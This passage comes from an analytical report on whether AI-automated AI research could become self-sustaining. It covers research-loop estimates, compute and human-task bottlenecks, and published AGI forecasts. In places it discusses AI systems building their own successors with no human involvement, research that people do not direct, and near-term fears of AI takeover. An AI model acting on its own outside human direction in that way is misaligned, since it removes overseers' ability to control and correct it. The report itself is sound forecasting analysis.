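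The product on the left is the strength of the loop. Its first factor, the return to research, combines λ and φ. Nobody can observe these directly, but the return can be estimated from two growth rates. When A grows at a steady rate, research effort rises just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so the return equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. In the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments each roughly tripled every year. The return is therefore about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

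The last factor, κ, measures how strongly capabilities respond to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling A has the same effect as doubling training compute, so they estimate κ from how ECI scores rise with compute. They define C as e^ECI, so κ is the number of ECI points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is about 6.5 points.

They have almost no data on ρ, the response of research effort to capabilities, so they ask how large it would have to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, ρ must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

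### Is one more point worth 15%?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI was making researchers four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point added about 9% to their productivity (ln 4 / 16), which gives a loop strength of 0.56. The table shows the results for other estimates of the gain.

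| Gain over 16 points | Origin of the figure | Rise per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Low end of METR's survey of technical workers | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | Kwa's lower limit for Anthropic | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | 16% | 1.01 |

The last row just passes the threshold, but the polls are the weakest evidence here. The users polled also had internal models stronger than Opus 4.8, so the gain was spread over more than 16 points. The figures measure only individual productivity. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain per researcher speeds up research only 2.1-fold if compute for experiments stays fixed, which cuts the 9% to 5%.

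However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model doubled the gain they had from Mythos 5. If they were right, and the model was less than four and a half points better, the response has already passed 15% per point.

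Other workers expect the opposite trend. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiplier of 2.5 for March 2027. At 15 ECI points a year, the multiplier grows by 3% per point in the first year and 1.5% in the second. These are guesses by people who mostly don't train AI models, so they are weak evidence about the leading companies.

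The return to research is also uncertain enough to change the result. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale to tenfold for all training methods together. If research effort triples each year, the low estimate raises the threshold to 18% per point. The high estimate lowers it to 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But effort may be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

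Another way to estimate ρ is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI by γ, a number that compares the value of better AI workers with the value of more of them. Existing data put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even if γ is 0.3, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and no company publishes this share. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but a little more data could change that conclusion.

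### What a doubled pace does and doesn't show

METR's finding at Anthropic makes it more likely that AI contributed substantially to the acceleration. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. However, AI can double the pace of progress without raising E above 1.

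Suppose A triples every year until a new generation of agents suddenly doubles research effort. All inputs then stay fixed, λ is 1 and E is 0.5. The growth rate of A doubles immediately, but by the time A has risen fourfold, about 11 months later, the rate has halved (4^(−0.5) = 0.5) and is back where it started. Growth then continues to slow. Measurements from the first few months would show a real acceleration caused by AI, even though the loop could not sustain it.

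A company can also keep up the faster pace for years by adding inputs, even with E below 1. Anthropic's compute and its use of agents were both growing while METR measured the company's progress. Some of that growth can't continue for long. For example, if agents' share of a company's research compute grows from 0.1% to 10%, it can't grow another 100-fold.

METR's estimates allow a rough check on ρ. By those estimates, Anthropic's pace is about twice the old rate with AI and 1.2 times without it. If better methods accounted for 41% of the old pace, as in the earlier example, and compute's contribution didn't change, then methods contributed 0.61 of the old pace without AI and 1.41 with it, a 2.3-fold increase. Over 16 ECI points, that averages 5% per point, or 10% if λ is 0.5 because added effort is partly duplicated. Both are below 15%. The newest models were more than 16 points ahead, which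 lowers the average further, but most of the effect may have come from the last few points.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation needs the pace to go on rising, and one doubling is not enough to establish that it will. Better evidence would be a company whose pace kept rising while its staff, its compute and its spending on agents stayed level. No leading company is likely to run that experiment on purpose, so researchers will have to estimate how much of each year's progress came from growing inputs.

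### Experiments that more labour can't replace

Agents could produce far more ideas than a company has chips to test. Whether this would stop AI-driven progress from sustaining itself depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, and AI multiplies labour by ten while compute for experiments stays fixed. If the two are perfect substitutes, research output rises 5.5-fold. If σ is 0.5, output rises 1.8-fold and can never more than double, however much labour AI adds. If σ is zero, output doesn't rise at all.

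Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated σ for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an acceleration. The second accounted for the larger experiments that companies need as their models grow, and its estimate of σ was close to zero.

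The choice between the versions depends on how far companies can rely on small experiments, which don't always predict what will work in a large model. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute and wages. In a paper with Cunningham and other economists, they call their own results inconclusive.

Companies could settle how well compute can substitute for research labour by giving research teams random amounts of each. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If neither doubling would help much without the other, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is low.

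### Work that only people can do

The same arithmetic applies to human work. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks, and only people can do the remaining 10%, such as deciding which results to trust. Even an unlimited supply of AI labour would leave research waiting for those people. Tadepalli calculates the most that research can then produce, as a multiple of what the people could do alone:

ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

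Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. At σ = 0, the ceiling is ten times the output of people alone. At 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's main calculation, it is about 370 times. The human share of tasks limits output in both cases, but nobody has measured σ for research tasks, so that limit could stop an acceleration early or leave room for an enormous one.

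### Growth spurts and narrow gains

AI will probably speed up some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute used in training, and AI improves only the second. When it makes that process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only from 55 to 50.5. Progress looks very fast at first, but overall efficiency can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

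Spurts are most likely where people can check results easily, as when agents make a model run faster on the same chips. Designing a new architecture is harder to check and may become the bottleneck. Some processes also have a limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. In a related model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, improvements are like apples on a tree, and AI can pick only those below a certain height. It picks those quickly, but then progress slows until AI can reach higher.

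Even a lasting acceleration in AI progress might not spread to most work. Sustaining it requires only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms, such as writing fast code and tuning training runs. The broad capabilities that determine how useful AI is in the rest of the economy may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

For broad capabilities to accelerate, E has to exceed 1 by enough to offset any weakening of the link from A to those capabilities. If E is 1.2 but each 1% rise in A makes the link 0.3% weaker, the relevant total is 0.9, which is below 1. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate while progress in broad capabilities slowed. There might be rapid discoveries in mathematics and software but little change in work that is hard to check. METR's 1.9-fold estimate comes mostly from checkable tasks, so it can't show whether the gains are spreading. They could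 still spread later, for example if narrow research agents discovered an algorithm that let models learn from very few examples.

### The case for an explosion after full automation

In a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assumed that AI had already automated all AI research and asked what would happen next. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so ρκ equals 1 even if the individual AI researchers get no better. Progress therefore accelerates whenever the return to research is above 1.

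Davidson and Eth put that return between 1 and 4, by comparing software improvement in several fields with the growth in research. Tadepalli lists other estimates. Davidson and Thomas Houlden got 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got 1.89 from language models. The lowest central estimate, from computer chess, is 0.83. Most of the evidence favours Davidson and Eth, though several of the ranges extend below 1.

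Their case is compatible with a weak loop in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is for agents that assist people, and the response could become much stronger once agents did everything. But full automation alone would not be enough to sustain progress, contrary to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. If the return were 0.83, progress at a fully automated laboratory would still slow down. It would also slow down if the laboratory had to wait for large experiments, because additional AI researchers could not replace the missing chips.

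Tadepalli doubts that having more researchers can make up for lower ability. In a standard Jones model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people still limit the pace of research because AI can't do their tasks, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers is spread over more tasks. Acceleration requires a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

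The return on efficiency comes out at 1.07, barely above the threshold, and the return on capability at 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within the published ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 trials. The ranges only show how much the published estimates disagree, so, as Tadepalli stresses, the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, so better measurements of the cost of running AI would reduce that uncertainty most.

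The figure of 3.45 is probably too optimistic. Tadepalli assumes that an agent can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and that task lengths are distributed as in METR's test suite. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. But METR chose those tasks for testing, not to represent how AI researchers spend their time, and agents still fail at some short tasks that need judgement. The calculation also covers only the compute used to run automated researchers, so we can't tell from it whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent the acceleration.

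### When revenue pays for more compute

So far, this section has treated compute as an outside input. In practice, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Training on those chips raises capabilities directly, and using them for experiments and to run agents helps researchers find better algorithms. With these effects included, progress can accelerate even if the original research loop does not exceed 1 by itself.

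Suppose each ECI point increases a company's budget by 4%, and the company expands every kind of compute in proportion. The effect through training compute is 0.04 × 6.5, or 0.26. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, the effect through experiments and agents adds another 0.17. Adding the 0.56 from the research loop brings the total to 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which is about 7% per ECI point at 15 points a year. That is enough to pass the threshold if better models caused all of the growth and budgets grew in line with revenue. Neither is certain, because some growth comes from customers who are only now adopting AI, and investors still pay for much of the spending. Todd also attributes the recent acceleration in revenue to Anthropic, whose growth might slow to the industry's rate now that it has caught up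 with OpenAI. With the lower estimate of 5% per point for research productivity, each ECI point would have to increase the budget by about 6%.

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the strength of this larger loop, and they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop. A company can start using a better model for research within days, but it may wait years for a data centre, and the physical limits on chips and power still apply. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

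## Which futures do forecasters expect, and what would tell them apart?

Published forecasts range from fully automated AI research in 2027 to AGI around 2050. Most fit one of four futures: a plateau, steady progress with people directing the research, a burst of acceleration that fades, or self-sustaining acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, lists three outcomes as plausible by 2030: a slowdown or plateau, progress at the current rate, or a dramatic acceleration.

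### Four sequences of events

A plateau could start if customers stopped increasing their spending on agents. Investors would then stop paying for larger data centres, and training compute would level off. Developers would run fewer large experiments and find fewer new methods, while reinforcement learning on longer tasks would bring smaller gains per dollar. If agents weren't good enough at research to make up for this, each new model would be barely better than the last. Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* comes closest to this future. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, considered continued improvement more likely than a plateau. Reasoning models had made large gains that year mostly without larger training runs, which suggested to them that developers would find more techniques. Benchmark scores kept rising over the following year, but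 so did spending, so the higher scores are weak evidence about whether progress would continue if spending stopped growing.

Under steady progress, agents do more of the programming and run more of the experiments, while people choose the questions and decide which results to trust. The faster work roughly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so capability keeps rising at about the present rate. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known defence of a future like this. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganize the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread only as fast as organizations and laws can adapt, and they expect people to stay in control.

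What AI companies have disclosed is consistent with humans directing AI research. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting of how many model improvements come from AI-generated ideas, so outsiders might not notice if this changed.

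METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about how fast AI changes the economy. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast without hospitals adopting them any sooner. But progress may not stay steady. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that if current trends merely continued, they would probably bring something like AGI and an intelligence explosion within three to four years, or one to two if progress accelerated.

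A burst would begin with agents speeding up the parts of AI development that software can check. The pace would double for a year or two, until the work that agents can't do took up most of the time. If chips also became harder to get, the pace would fall back. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar growth spurts. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If so, the acceleration should end when those inputs stop growing so fast. Todd had similarly suggested that Mythos Preview might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. An increase like that brings future gains forward, and a company can't keep repeating it.

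In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of self-sustaining acceleration. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027, then runs huge numbers of agents as researchers. Each generation of agents helps build a better one, and the company has superintelligence by the end of the year.

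Not everyone who wrote the scenario considered 2027 the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, presented it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed and put the team's own median dates later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the overall timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also describes a trade-off between detail and likelihood. If a story contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. An error in a detail such as OpenBrain's security is therefore weak evidence against the predicted acceleration.

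### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project now forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

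The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given probabilities for an AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Clark, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), the paper's extrapolations concern research projects that take people months, and the researchers call these extrapolations tentative.

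The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about general AI. One is about a "weakly general" system, which must pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a video game. The other is about a stronger system, which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, a task that requires robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

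| Forecaster | Milestone and condition | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Clark | Successor built without human involvement | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher (a company target) | March 2028 | Repeated in 2026 |
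| September paper | Automation of months-long research projects | Possible by mid-2028 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

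### What changed after METR's report

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name METR's November report as the biggest single reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of an SAR before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

They calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about what you get by dividing a pace of 2 with AI by a pace of 1.2 without it. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive:

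- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only the runs of their own model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also have had a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

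These results agree fairly well, but most of the methods rely on evidence from one company, so an error in that evidence could shift several dates together. The filtered model is especially sensitive to such an error. If Anthropic's true pace were 1.3 times the old rate, the low end of METR's range, and AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, and the filter would have kept the wrong runs. The filter also keeps runs that were very unlikely under the model, and a mismatch that large could instead mean the model is wrong in some other way. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors but reached no strong conclusions.

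Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, changed his forecast less because he had already expected a substantial acceleration. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

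Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The article says such near-term fears are unusual even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion objected that METR's redacted report left out too much to be convincing.

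OpenAI's target didn't change, and The Indian Express restated it in its coverage of METR's findings. The figures from Clark, Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and the September paper all predate the report, so they can't show whether it changed those forecasters' minds.

### Why the dates are decades apart

Much of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from differing definitions. An SAR only has to do AI research, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An SAR could exist for years while AI remained worse at therapy than a good psychotherapist. On Metaculus, adding harder requirements such as robotics moves the predicted date by about four years.

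Both forecasts are conditional. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by the median gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so an unconditional median would be later. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies and governments don't deliberately slow progress. If OpenAI and Anthropic both paused for most of 2027, the absence of a SAR would not prove the forecast wrong.

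Forecasters also disagree about how useful today's agents are. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, predicted the Automated Coder partly from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is the present uplift, U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and D is the doubling time, the wait is

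D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)].

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. These estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months after August 2026, in about May 2028. Using other figures from the same post changes the date a great deal.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
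|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 (his rough lower bound, from a METR trial) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

All three rows use the same calculation, but their dates still spread over three years. Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because forecasts based on uplift, revenue and METR's time horizons gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three forecasts, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured figures that confirmed their views.

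Evidence from real work doesn't settle the matter, partly because the results depend on the kind of work. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated how long a task agents can manage inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on randomly chosen company tasks is only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimates a horizon about 20 times longer than METR's. If METR's figure is 12 hours, the horizon would be four to six hours on typical company tasks and about 240 hours on easily checked ones. Someone who thinks AI research consists mostly of easily checked tasks will therefore expect it to be automated much sooner.

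Assumptions about feedback widen the range further. Dates based on the present acceleration will be too early if the research loop is too weak to sustain itself, while straight-line forecasts will be too late if it is strong enough. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project tried to allow for what his model leaves out. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

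### How earlier forecasts turned out

Two of Redwood Research's forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 now look too low. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, as thezvi reports, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, well below the 1.7 times that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's report. Redwood also expected the horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times METR's, rather than 20 times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough, and that forecast is still open.

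Experts may be making the same mistake on a larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 forecast could still be right, because its definition of AGI includes work that benchmarks cover poorly.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, now only months away, may prove too optimistic. Amodei describes such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a testable prediction and calls it unlikely to come true.

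AI 2027 mostly predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update gave 70–90%. By then, the scenario's section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", looked accurate. The section for mid-2026 was less accurate, because China hadn't merged its AI projects as predicted, and a survey showed that AI mattered less to the public than the scenario predicted.

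An overall grade doesn't show which predictions failed. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that by the graders' own estimate, AI's uplift to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figure. The graders had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, which explains part of the shortfall in uplift.

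By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the AI-driven speed-up, which in February had been the prediction furthest behind the scenario, was five months ahead of it. AI's contribution may have jumped in those nine months, but the two grades also rely on different evidence. The February grade used the forecasters' own estimate, while the November grade used METR's study of a single company. Until other companies allow similar studies, the November grade is weaker evidence of a lead over the scenario than it appears.

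The scenario got attention partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier record. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, and four years later Astral Codex Ten judged that it read like a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the period, though a single good forecast could be luck. Lifland, a careful forecaster, has also changed his dates substantially on new evidence. His median for AI that matches top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to about 2035 the following January, and by November 2026 he expected an SAR in 2027.

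### What to watch until late 2028

A year of data could distinguish a plateau from steady progress. Distinguishing a burst from self-sustaining acceleration will take longer, because progress in 2027 would be fast in both cases. The two would differ only once growth in chips, staff and spending on agents slows. Even an SAR in 2027 would not show which was happening, because full automation alone might not sustain the acceleration.

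Observers would also need figures for unreleased models, because a deliberate pause could look like a plateau in a chart of public releases.

Todd suggests watching the price of computing power. In spring 2026, an Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten agents of GPT-5's ability. If each agent could replace an employee who costs $50 an hour, the chip would do $500 of work an hour, and rents could rise much higher. A steep rise would be strong evidence against a plateau, but it could come from ordinary growth in demand rather than an acceleration.

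The table gives observations that would separate the four futures, assuming no long deliberate pause.

| What to observe | Plateau | Steady progress | Burst that fades | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, including unreleased models | Gains a point or less a year | Gains about 15 points a year throughout | Gains far more than 15 for a year or two, then falls back | Takes less time over each further 15 points |
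| Pace when growth in chips, staff and agent spending slows | Falls almost to zero | Slows moderately | Loses most of the recent speed-up | Keeps rising |
| The same real company tasks, given to each new model | Success levels off on every kind of task | Success rises gradually on most kinds | Success jumps on easily checked tasks, then stalls | Success rises ever faster on tasks that improve AI |
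| AI research with no people choosing the questions | Produces almost no improvements | Falls well behind research that people direct | Works for code and training speed, but stalls on new designs | Keeps speeding up through several generations of models |
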